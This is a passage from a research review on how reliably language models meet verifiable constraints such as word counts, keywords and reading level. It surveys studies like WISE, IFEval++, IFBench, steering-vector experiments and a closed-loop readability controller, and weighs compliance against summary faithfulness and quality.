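| Llama-3.3-70B, one attribute at a time in random order | 11.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, PACO | 7.6 | 4.9 | 3.8 |

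PACO halved the 70B model's length error of 15.7 words. More than half of that gain came from extra attempts, because adjusting attributes in a random order with the same number of attempts cut the error to 11.2 words. The rest came from searching for a better order. On news articles, PACO cut the same model's length error from 10.9 words to 4.8, and random order cut it to 6.6.

PACO selects summaries using the same measurements later used to evaluate them, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Ryu and colleagues also don't report how many summaries came acceptably close to every target at once, so these results can't be compared with the all-pass rates for essays.

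Length was the attribute PACO adjusted most often, and the larger model tended to adjust it in the later steps. This makes sense because changes to other attributes also affect length. For instance, adding names and figures to make a summary more specific usually makes it longer.

Topic scores barely fell, from 0.800 to 0.795 on the meetings. When Ryu and colleagues changed the weights to heavily favour topic and speaker, the topic score returned to 0.800 and the length error returned to 15.8 words, about the same as without PACO.

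The length error was larger when the model planned its own revisions than when it was given a single request. The model tended to produce the same few plans for every document and to adjust attributes that were already right. PACO avoids this by measuring the summary after each revision, but the 70B model took 196 seconds per summary with PACO and 23 seconds without it.

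## Does compliance survive a change of wording?

Users can state the same constraint in many ways. A checker would use the same word count to score a summary requested "in exactly 60 words" and one requested with "no more and no fewer than 60 words". Most tests, though, use one fixed wording for each constraint, so their scores reflect both whether a model can meet the constraint and how familiar it is with that wording. A model trained on thousands of examples of "exactly 60 words" may do well with that phrase and badly with a rarer one that means the same.

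*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (October 2026) presents WISE, a test of this problem. The researchers wrote 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system, and set a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words for each. They sent the requests to 13 models in several wordings that all required exactly the target number of words, and collected three answers to each prompt. The same checker counted the words in the whole visible answer each time and failed any answer that missed the target by even one word.

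The table shows how often the answers had the right number of words, where N is the target. The first six wordings come from the main experiment and the other four from a follow-up with the same requests and models. The average covers 11 models and leaves out two Gemini models whose recorded answers averaged two to four words whatever the target, perhaps because the software didn't save them properly.

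| Wording | Average of 11 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | 82.3% | 62.7% | 54.7% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | 78.3% | 67.0% | 38.3% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | 79.3% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 79.0% | 43.0% | 4.7% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | 81.3% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
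| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | 80.3% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% | 67.7% | 57.7% | 36.3% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% | 59.7% | 54.3% | 4.0% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% | 24.0% | 32.3% | 7.7% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% | 67.0% | 62.3% | 36.0% |

Phrasing the instruction as "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered average compliance by 20.5 points compared with the plain wording and raised the average miss from 0.7 words to 3.0. Random variation between runs doesn't explain this, because when the researchers repeated the plain wording in the follow-up, average compliance was 49.2%, almost the same as before.

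Some failures were narrow. Given the plain wording and a target of five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Jupiter is the largest planet." With the "avoid using" wording, it added "here" to the end and missed the target by one word. Other answers seem unrelated to the target. Under "Use no word count except N", GPT-5.5 gave the chemical symbol for gold as just "Au", though it wrote a correct five-word sentence for the plain version. Answers of one or two words made up 9.3% of the total with the "Use no word count except N" wording and 0.5% with the plain one.

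The averages also don't show how much the models differed. The "avoid using" wording reduced Haiku's compliance to almost nothing but barely affected Claude Opus 4.8, which had trouble with "Use no word count except N" instead. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with "Do not use more or fewer than N words" than with the plain request.

### Is negative wording to blame?

Most of the weak wordings are negative, so one might suspect that models simply handle negation badly. But "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" contains a double negative and did as well as the plain wording. Positive wordings can also do badly. In a control experiment with nine of the models, the researchers compared the plain wording with two longer positive ones:

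| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8% |

Putting the number at the end lowered compliance by 18 points even without negation, nearly as much as the "avoid using" wording did. Part of that drop probably comes from the sentence being longer. The two longer positive wordings are about equally long, so the 11.5-point gap between them is a better estimate of the effect of the number's position. This effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the number came last, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 60%.

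The ten wordings in the larger table also follow a pattern that the study was not designed to test. The three that contain "exactly N words" scored 47% to 50%. The four that contain "N words" without "exactly" scored 34% to 41%, and the three that end in a bare number scored 19% to 29%. We would expect something like this if models respond more to a familiar phrase than to the logic of the whole sentence. But the wordings differ in other ways, and not every model fits the pattern, so this explanation is only plausible. Asking for "exactly 60 words" still has no downside for someone who wants a summary of that length.

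The models may also have complied less often because the unusual wordings were unclear. To check this, the researchers asked five people whether the plain wording and five of the "avoid" and "no other" wordings required exactly N words. Each wording got 20 judgements (five people judging four targets each), and at least 18 were "yes". All 20 were "yes" for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet compliance with it was 12 points lower than with the plain wording.

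So people can work out what these sentences mean, but they didn't have to write any answers, and they too might make more mistakes when an instruction is awkward. Few users would write "Use no word count except 60". The result for the sentence that ends in the number is more worrying, because a careful person could easily write "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 60".

### Does the best model stay the best?

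Changing the wording affects some models' scores more than others, so it can change which model someone should choose. With "Use no word count except N", 24% of model pairs reversed their order relative to the plain wording. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", 18.5% of pairs reversed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from sixth place to last.

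Some reversals would happen without any change of wording, because models with similar scores can swap places by chance. In the published scores for each model, 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) changed order between the two runs of the plain wording, which gives a rough estimate of how many reversals to expect by chance. The smallest effect in the study, 7.4% of pairs for "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", is therefore no more than chance would produce, while the 24% figure is well above that level.

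### Keywords, ranges and JSON

The researchers also tried other constraints, each in a positive, a "do not" and an "avoid" wording. These are the averages for the six models they used for all three tests:

| Constraint | Positive | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Return only valid JSON with the requested fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

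The keyword test had the largest drop. Models mostly failed by leaving the word out, not by repeating it, so they may have read a negative instruction about a word as a ban on it. GPT-4o mini fell from 70.3% with the positive wording to 9.3% with "avoid", but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 88.0% to 91.0%. No one checked how people read the keyword instructions, so we can't say how much of the drop comes from wording that would also confuse a person.

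The range test is closer to what most users want from a summary, since it accepts small misses. Wording mattered much less on this test. The 3.6-point drop for "do not" could be chance, but the 8.8-point drop for "avoid" probably isn't.

For JSON, a structured data format that other programs can read, the "avoid" wording seemed to help, and *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* treats this as evidence that the direction of the effect depends on the constraint. The evidence is thin, because nearly the whole increase comes from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%. The average of the other five models fell slightly, from 14.3% to 13.7%, and four of them scored below 7% with every wording. In the published examples, the data looked fine but the model had wrapped it in formatting marks, which the strict checker rejected. Answers like these would pass under IFEval's loose verdict, which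 also tests a response without its first and last lines.

WISE is good evidence that a single wording can give a misleading score. However, its exact-count answers are only 5 to 12 words long and most of its requests are factual questions, so it is weak evidence about how far a longer summary would miss its target. The researchers also turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, so WISE doesn't show whether counting a draft's words before replying, as some reasoning models do, would reduce the effect of wording.

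### Ten versions of the same request

Dong and colleagues (December 2025) tested a wider range of changes on longer texts, including blog posts and letters. They began with a small experiment on word limits, using 48 IFEval prompts and varying the requested length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, as a minimum, a maximum or an approximate target. The results for the small model Qwen3-8B jumped up and down from one number to the next. Raising a limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words could make many responses fail, even though the higher limit is easier to meet.

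They then built IFEval++, which contains each of IFEval's 541 prompts in ten versions: the original and nine variants written by a language model. One of the originals asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to get a good night's sleep. There are three variants of each of these kinds:

- Rephrasings keep the task and the constraint but change the sentence, for instance to "the post should be at least 400 words long".
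- Distractors add a compatible constraint, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The checker still scores only the original constraint.
- Reconfigurations change a detail of the constraint or the task, for instance to "around 450 words".

A model is reliable on a prompt only if it passes all ten versions:

reliable@10 = prompts with all ten versions passed / all prompts

This resembles the all-pass rate, except that it combines verdicts on ten separate responses instead of several constraints on one. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. These are some of the results:

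| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rephrasings | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 77.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

GPT-5's score fell by 18% of its original value and Qwen3-0.6B's by 62%, the largest drop of any model tested. Some drop is expected because a model has ten chances to fail instead of one. If GPT-5 failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass all ten 66% of the time. Its actual rate of 78% is higher because its failures tend to occur on the same prompts.

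A fairer baseline is to send the same prompt ten times. Dong and colleagues did this for four models, with some randomness in the output. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten attempts on 85.6% of the prompts, compared with 71.0% when the ten versions differed. Across the four models, varying the prompt lowered the pass rate by 12 to 18 points more than repeating it did, so the variations have an effect beyond randomness.

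Rephrasing accounts for little of the drop in compliance on IFEval++. Llama-3.3-70B lost only about three points when it had to pass three rephrasings as well as the original. Its pass rate was 80.0% with three distractors instead, which add a demand, and 80.6% with three reconfigurations, which set a different target. The headline figures for IFEval++ therefore mostly reflect small changes to the request, and the evidence that ordinary rephrasing causes failures is much weaker.

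This seems to contradict WISE, but two differences between the tests could explain it. The published example of an IFEval++ rephrasing keeps the key phrase "at least 400 words", whereas the rephrasings in WISE were designed to break up the key phrase. Confusing wording is also more likely to cause failure when a model can barely meet the constraint. Most of IFEval's constraints are easy for strong models, while the models in WISE met the exact count only half the time even with the plain wording.

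The type of constraint mattered a great deal in IFEval++ too. Averaged over six strong models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pass rates were as follows:

| Constraint | Single responses | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Include a title | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| Include keywords | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| Number of bullet points | 94.8% | 88.1% |
| Forbidden words | 94.3% | 69.8% |
| Number of words | 89.7% | 63.3% |
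| Number of sentences | 86.2% | 55.4% |
| Capital letters only | 79.7% | 38.7% |

Word limits, sentence limits and bans on particular words, three of the less reliable types, are common in requests for summaries. GPT-5 was much steadier than the other models on word count, at 96.0% for single responses and 88.0% for all ten versions.

Text unrelated to the constraint can also affect compliance. When Dong and colleagues gave models a persona to play, reliability over the ten versions fell by up to 8.2%. Adding a message that encouraged the model to follow instructions better did not help.

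Rankings also changed here. Gemma-3-27B was 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh on all ten versions. The leading models mostly stayed near the top, and GPT-5 was first on both measures.

A language model also screened the variants for errors such as contradictory constraints, and in tests it caught more than 99% of deliberately flawed prompts. Any faulty variant it missed would lower every model's score. But GPT-5 passed all ten versions of 78.4% of the prompts, so at most about a fifth of the prompts can have unanswerable variants.

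### Constraints that models haven't practised

Rewording a constraint is a fairly mild test, since the model may still have been trained on many examples of that type of constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that such training explains much of the success on IFEval. The benchmark has only 25 types of constraint, and developers know what they are. The Nemotron-4 340B report, for example, describes making training data by combining instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

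Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 58 types of constraint that are not in IFEval. A response may have to include exactly N numbers, use several different conjunctions, or contain two statements for every question. The researchers collected some of the ideas from language model users and wrote the rest themselves. They attached one or two constraints to each of 300 requests from real conversations, and annotators checked that each combination made sense.

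In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 scored below 50% on IFBench. An eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its particular constraints without learning to follow precise instructions in general.

The gap between the two scores doesn't prove this, because the researchers chose difficult constraints on purpose. Keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions is harder than leaving out commas, even for a model trained on neither.

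Their training experiments are better evidence. They rewarded the Tülu model when a checker passed its output, and varied which constraints it trained on. In one experiment, training and test used the same types of constraint but different numbers. For instance, the model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently did worse on IFEval than when it had trained on the test's numbers, so part of what it learned applied only to the numbers it had seen. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on those numbers alone, and often better.

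Skills didn't always carry over between kinds of constraint either. Leaving length or keyword constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most, which suggests that training on the other types was a poor substitute. Leaving out formatting or capitalisation constraints made hardly any difference.

But practice did help with unfamiliar constraints. After training on IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench, the Tülu model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. If the model had only memorised the constraints it practised, its IFBench score would have stayed about the same. Adding more of IFEval's own types to the training helped mainly on IFEval. The overfitting claim is therefore partly right. A high IFEval score overstates how well a model will handle a constraint it hasn't met before, but some of the skill transfers.

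### What do the newest IFBench scores mean?

Scores on IFBench have risen quickly since then. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, published results in May from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 77.1% and GPT-5.5 with 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index of ability.

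Claude models did much better in other tests of constraints. Opus 4.7 came second in Vasileva's test of up to twelve constraints, though it had a larger output limit than its rivals. Its successor, Opus 4.8, had the highest score for the plain wording in WISE. The choice of test can therefore change the ranking at least as much as the wording does.

Ai2 wrote in May that IFBench had not saturated. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its general index "due to saturation", because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since Grok and Claude had been more than 20 points apart only a month earlier. Scores at the very top have hardly moved, though. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page still had Grok 4.3 in first place with 83.3%, about one prompt in 300 ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both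 with 82.9%. All three models date from the first half of the year. The company had said it would keep testing new releases, and if it tested those of the autumn, none of them beat 82.9%.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the 58 constraints still are. Ai2 released the benchmark's code in 2025, so developers could build training data from the same constraint types, as some did with IFEval. Even the small LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct scores close to 50%, a level that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach in mid-2025. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis doubts that most laboratories train for this kind of skill, and says scores cluster by model family. That clustering is consistent with differences in training priorities, but it doesn't show whether the high-scoring families learned to follow unfamiliar instructions or practised these ones.

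## Does obeying a constraint cost accuracy or quality?

A summary that keeps to 60 words can be worse than the one the model would have written without a limit. Sometimes this is unavoidable. If the source lists eight objections and each takes ten words to state, a 60-word summary has to leave out at least two. The loss is avoidable when a text that meets the constraint could be just as good but the model fails to write it. A compliance rate doesn't measure either kind of loss, since a 58-word summary with an invented objection still counts as a success.

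### Completeness against conciseness

Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, studied a conflict that looks unavoidable. In their main scoring method, a language model lists a document's key facts and notes which sentences of the summary express them. Two scores follow:

completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

conciseness = summary sentences that express a key fact / all summary sentences

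Suppose an article has ten key facts, and a summary covers six of them in three sentences, each with at least one key fact. The summary's completeness is 0.6 and its conciseness is 1. Conciseness here measures how free a summary is of padding, not how short it is, so a summary can in principle score 1 on both.

To show that completeness and conciseness conflict, the researchers correlated the two scores across summaries that scored high on at least one of them. The correlation fell from −0.04 with a cut-off of 0.5 to −0.85 with a cut-off of 0.9. Much of this negative correlation comes from selecting the summaries this way. If two unrelated scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, keeping only the cases with at least one score above 0.9 would produce a rank correlation of about −0.67.

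The models' responses to different requests are better evidence. Each model had to write summaries that prioritised completeness, prioritised conciseness, or balanced the two. The published averages for the first two requests leave out summaries that were perfect on both scores. With those included, GPT-4o averaged about 0.83 for completeness and 0.50 for conciseness when asked to prioritise completeness, 0.78 and 0.62 when asked to balance the two, and 0.73 and 0.69 when asked to prioritise conciseness. GPT-4o therefore gave up some content to reduce padding.

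The measure of control is the logarithm of the ratio of completeness to conciseness, with the sign reversed when the request puts conciseness first. Before any reversal, zero means the two are equal and a positive number means completeness is higher. GPT-4o's average fell from 0.62 to 0.27 to 0.08 across the three requests, so it moved in the right direction but still leaned slightly towards completeness when asked to favour conciseness.

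Liu, Ding and Henao compared commercial models with small open models, including a Llama-3.1-8B they had trained to improve both scores and respond to the three requests. They conclude that the commercial models were controllable but had lower overall quality, which they define as the harmonic mean of the two scores. The table shows overall quality for the balanced request. The second scorer is a different model-based method that rates summaries from 1 to 5.

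| Model | Main scorer (0 to 1) | Second scorer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.81 | 3.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for this task | 0.76 | 3.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 3.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 3.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.66 | 3.35 |

The conclusion holds for GPT-4o and Gemini on the main scorer, but GPT-4 Turbo scored highest. On the second scorer, GPT-4o came first and the trained Llama model scored below all three commercial models. The Llama model had an advantage on the main scorer because it was trained on that scorer's ratings. These results are weak evidence that controllable models write worse summaries.

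A small human test supports the claim that the trained model could shift its balance. Five people compared pairs of its summaries with equal numbers of sentences, and 85% of the time they picked the one written when the model was asked to be more complete. The sentences could still differ in length, so the more complete summaries may simply have been longer.

### Losses that the constraint doesn't require

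A test for avoidable losses has to use constraints that the model could meet without changing its answer. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, did this for mathematics, multi-step reasoning questions and programming. They kept only the tasks a model had solved and turned five properties of its correct answer into constraints: length, a keyword, style, method and structure. For example, if the answer had three paragraphs, the new request could ask for three paragraphs. The model then tried the task again.

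Models could have met every constraint by repeating their original answers, yet all 21 failed some tasks they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving 96.7% of the mathematics problems, 85.0% of the questions and 92.6% of the programming tasks a second time. GPT-4.1 mini met 90.9% of the constraints on IFEval but solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks a second time.

The constraints don't account for all of this loss. A model that barely solved a problem once may fail the next time for any reason. Qi and colleagues checked for this by rewording the mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained versions, without adding constraints. They describe the resulting drop as negligible, but it averaged 5.4% across the six models tested, compared with 10.6% for the constrained versions. About half of the loss in mathematics therefore occurred without any constraint. They didn't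 report the same check for the other two kinds of task, where the losses were larger.

Some failures also had the right solution in the wrong form, such as a number without its unit. The rest were reasoning errors. Telling the models to put the correct solution first and the constraints second didn't reliably help.

In the study, eight models had to include between one and 16 keywords in their solutions to mathematics problems. They met more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems, so a high compliance rate does not show that the answers are correct. The study did not include summaries.

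Asking a model to be brief may make it less accurate. *Phare* (2025), a safety test for language models, found that most models gave more false information when told to answer concisely. Language models used as judges often prefer longer answers, which could have produced this result, so the researchers checked 50 verdicts on concise answers and 50 on ordinary ones. They found three errors in each group.

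Those models were answering questions, whereas a summariser can take its facts from the source text. In the study by Liu, Ding and Henao, one scorer gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.96 for faithfulness when it was asked to prioritise completeness and 0.89 when it was asked to prioritise conciseness. GPT-4o scored 0.94 and 0.91. But a second scorer gave Gemini 0.95 for both requests and GPT-4o 0.97 and 0.98, so it isn't clear that asking for concise summaries makes them less faithful.

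Errors can also be more common at the end of a summary. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) divided summaries by Llama-3.1-8B into five parts and found that the last part tended to be the least faithful. With Wikipedia sources of about 8,000 tokens, faithfulness fell from 0.80 in the first part to 0.63 in the last. With scientific papers of about 6,000 tokens, it was 0.81 in both parts. These figures come from the shorter of the two summary lengths tested, so a lower word limit wouldn't necessarily prevent the decline.

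### Closer to the source but harder to read

Constraints on faithfulness can also make summaries worse. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and the small model Phi-4-mini summarise 500 computer-generated menstrual-health records for patients. The records included details such as the day of the cycle, sleep, heart rate and symptoms. Each model summarised every record in three ways, which gave 4,500 summaries.

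In the first setting, the models received the record and few instructions. In the second, they also received rules to stay close to the record, keep its uncertainty and avoid diagnoses. The third added plain definitions of medical terms. These are the averages for the three models:

| What the model received | Unsupported claims | Overconfident claims | Omitted items | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
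| Record | 24.2% | 29.7% | 22.0% | 8.6 |
| Record and rules | 18.8% | 26.3% | 20.5% | 10.6 |
| Record, rules and definitions | 17.8% | 24.8% | 19.4% | 11.0 |

"Overconfident claims" state something as certain although the record is incomplete or uncertain. The rules made the summaries more faithful but raised the reading grade by two years. The definitions, which were supposed to make the text easier to read, raised it slightly further.

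Cachola and colleagues found that the reading grade is a poor measure of difficulty, but the Dale-Chall score, which depends on word familiarity, also rose when the models received the rules. The summaries became longer too. One of GPT-4o's grew from 92 words to 124 with the rules and 191 with the definitions. The shortest version ended with advice to rest and praise for the patient's self-care. Such remarks are easy to read but have little support in a health record, so removing them could both improve faithfulness and raise the reading grade.

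Some of the conflict between faithfulness and plain language is probably avoidable. For example, "Your cycle may be irregular" is cautious and still easy to read. Ayadi and colleagues didn't test whether the models could follow the rules while writing at a requested grade level, so their study shows a side effect of the rules, not the best available compromise.

The researchers used a trained classifier to check whether the record supported each claim, and no clinician or patient reviewed the results. In the third setting, the definitions could also count as support for a claim, so the small improvement over the second setting is hard to interpret. Phi-4-mini seemed to omit more when given the rules, but the researchers suspect that the classifier missed facts the model had paraphrased.

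Asking for plain language can also reduce accuracy. In Qiu and colleagues' study of health answers, asking for a grade 6 reading level made one small model's advice less accurate but not another's, which again suggests that the loss isn't inevitable.

### What happens when the push is stronger?

If a model's response to a plain request isn't satisfactory, a developer can change the model's internal state directly. While the model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The developer can add another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to this list to push the output towards a property such as a positive tone.

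Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested this on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each property, they wrote 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property, such as a positive and a negative version. They then calculated:

steering vector = average of (state for positive text − state for negative text)

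new state = old state + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets the strength of steering, and a negative λ steers in the opposite direction. On news articles, Llama-3.2-1B's summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Prompting for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at λ = 1 and 0.79 at λ = 2. Steering gave more control than prompting in small models and about the same control in larger ones.

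Strengths above 2 damaged the summaries. The models first invented facts that matched the requested tone, such as positive events that the article didn't mention, and then began to repeat the same words. Larger models' summaries were damaged less. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

We don't know how often steering led to invented facts, because Braun and colleagues found them by reading examples and don't report a rate. Some of their quality scores also measure similarity to a human reference summary, so a change in tone would lower those scores even if the summary were faithful. The repetition is better evidence that steering damaged the summaries.

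Moderate steering can also distort a summary. In one published example, the neutral summary reported a warning that the United States would cause an economic disaster unless it raised its debt limit. With a steering strength of 1 towards complex language and a matching prompt, Llama-3.2-3B wrote that "The United States is precipitating a global economic calamity", turning the warning into a statement of fact. The study presents this output as a successful change of style.

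Adding a prompt to steering produced the same change in sentiment at a lower steering strength. Gemma-3-12B needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point with steering alone, but only 0.5 with the prompt added. At equal strength, the combination did more damage than steering alone, so the advantage depends on keeping the strength low.

A strong style can also make other constraints harder to meet. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) added the same IFEval-style constraints to role-play tasks with and without a persona. The persona reduced compliance mainly for constraints that competed with writing in character.

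### Are obedient models less faithful?

In 2024 there was good reason to think that obeying a constraint costs accuracy or quality. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B first to answer questions and write summaries from supplied texts, and then to follow general instructions. Its instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Short outputs also became less faithful, so longer outputs don't fully explain the loss.

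The team also tried the opposite order, training Vicuna-7B, a model already trained on conversations, to stay close to supplied texts. Its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%.

The test prompts for faithfulness included an instruction not to add new information, so every unsupported claim also broke an instruction. The experiment shows a conflict between two sets of training examples, not between obedience and faithfulness as such. Wu and colleagues reduced the conflict by training on outputs that scored well on both obedience and faithfulness.

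Later models don't show the same pattern. In the study by Liu, Ding and Henao, the four commercial models had average faithfulness scores of 0.93 or 0.94 on the main scorer, compared with 0.81 to 0.90 for the open models. A model can therefore follow instructions well and still be faithful, but the commercial models are generally stronger, so their higher scores may not come from instruction training.

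Human raters still find shortcomings in much newer models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (June 2026), raters compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5, without knowing who had written each one. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. On scales from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

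A fluent summary from a 2026 model may still omit information or contain errors. The study can't show how much of this is due to constraints, because it has no matching summaries written without them. The human summaries also came from existing datasets, so their writers weren't answering the same prompts as the models.

### What a fair test would measure

The simplest improvement is to count the outputs that are both compliant and faithful, because separate averages don't show how many are both.

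To measure the constraint's effect, a test also needs summaries that the same model wrote without it. For the union request, researchers could collect summaries that readers found accurate and complete and that happened to be under 60 words. They would then add "under 60 words" to the request and count how many of the new summaries were worse. To estimate how many get worse by chance, they would also reword the request without adding a limit, as in the mathematics test by Qi and colleagues.

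When a 60-word limit forces a summary to omit something, it is better to judge the summary against the number of requested points a careful person can fit within the limit than to expect it to be complete. The list of points should come from the request, because scoring against a general list of key facts would penalise a summary for leaving out the employer's offer even if the request didn't call for it.

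Researchers should ask readers whether the text is clear rather than rely on readability formulas. If a model has been trained on one scorer's ratings, they should use a different scorer, or preferably people, to test whether its summaries have improved.

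## Can training, planning or outside checks make compliance reliable?

Each attempt to fix a failure also tests an explanation for it. If a model meets a constraint once a program measures its drafts, it was already able to write suitable text and mainly lacked the measurement. If it improves only with training, it was probably missing a skill. But many published comparisons change several things at once, so a fix can work for reasons other than the ones its inventors give.

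### A program that measures while the model edits

Retkowski and Waibel got good results on length by having a program count the words and request revisions. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (September 2026), from a team at Tampere University in Finland, applies the same idea to reading level. The model only writes and edits, while fixed code handles all measurements and decisions. The texts were English reading passages, not summaries.

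The code measures difficulty as the average of four readability formulas that estimate a US school grade, including Flesch-Kincaid. There are five target levels, each with its own band of grades. Suppose the target is Level 1, which covers grades 6 to 8, and a passage averages grade 9.4. One round then works as follows:

1. The code calculates how far the passage is from the middle of the band, in units of half the band's width. Here that is |9.4 − 7| / 1 = 2.4, and anything up to 1 is inside the band.
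2. The code chooses a type of edit: different words, different sentence structure, or both.
3. The model makes those replacements and leaves the rest of the passage alone.
4. The code measures the grade again and checks how many of the source's names, numbers and main keywords are still there.
5. The code accepts the edit if enough of them remain and the passage is now inside the band or closer to its middle. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another type.

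The score for step 4 is:

fidelity = 0.45 × share of names kept + 0.35 × share of numbers kept + 0.20 × share of keywords kept

An edit needs a fidelity of at least 0.72, or 0.85 for some small changes. If the edited passage averages grade 8.3 and keeps all the names, 80% of the numbers and 90% of the keywords, its fidelity is 0.91 and its distance has fallen to 1.3, so the code accepts it and starts another round. The loop stops when the passage is inside the band, or after five rounds.

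The paper says the code rejects any edit that drops names, numbers or keywords, but the formula is more lenient. A passage that kept every name and keyword but lost four out of five numbers would score exactly 0.72 and could pass. The check also misses altered facts. As the researchers point out, changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" keeps the number.

These are the shares of passages that reached the target band:

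| Model | Single prompt | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31.6% | 92.5% |
| grok-4.1-fast | 21.1% | 98.8% |
| gemini-3-flash | 31.6% | – |
| deepseek-v3.2 | – | 95.0% |

The loop took fewer than two rounds on average, and fidelity averaged 0.92 to 0.93. It used roughly 9,000 to 20,000 tokens per accepted passage, depending on the model.

The comparison has two serious weaknesses. First, the single prompt had to produce a passage from scratch, while the loop edited existing passages. Some of those may have started close to the target, and the paper doesn't report how close. Second, the loop had several attempts at changing the difficulty. A fairer test would start from the same passages and include a version in which the model rewrites each one as many times as the loop does, but without any measurements.

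The loop probably has a real effect even so, because the errors from single prompts were large and consistent. At the two easiest levels, passages were about two to three grades too easy. At the two hardest, they were about nine to 12 grades too hard. Asking again without feedback would probably repeat such errors, whereas a program can detect them and tell the model which way to edit. (Qiu and colleagues found the opposite error at high levels, with text that was too easy, so a fixed correction wouldn't suit every model and prompt.)

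The second weakness is that the loop edits a passage until its readability score is in the target band, then counts that same score as success. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are "close to tautological" as a claim about difficulty. The loop is useful if the requirement is a formula score, but readability formulas agree poorly with readers.

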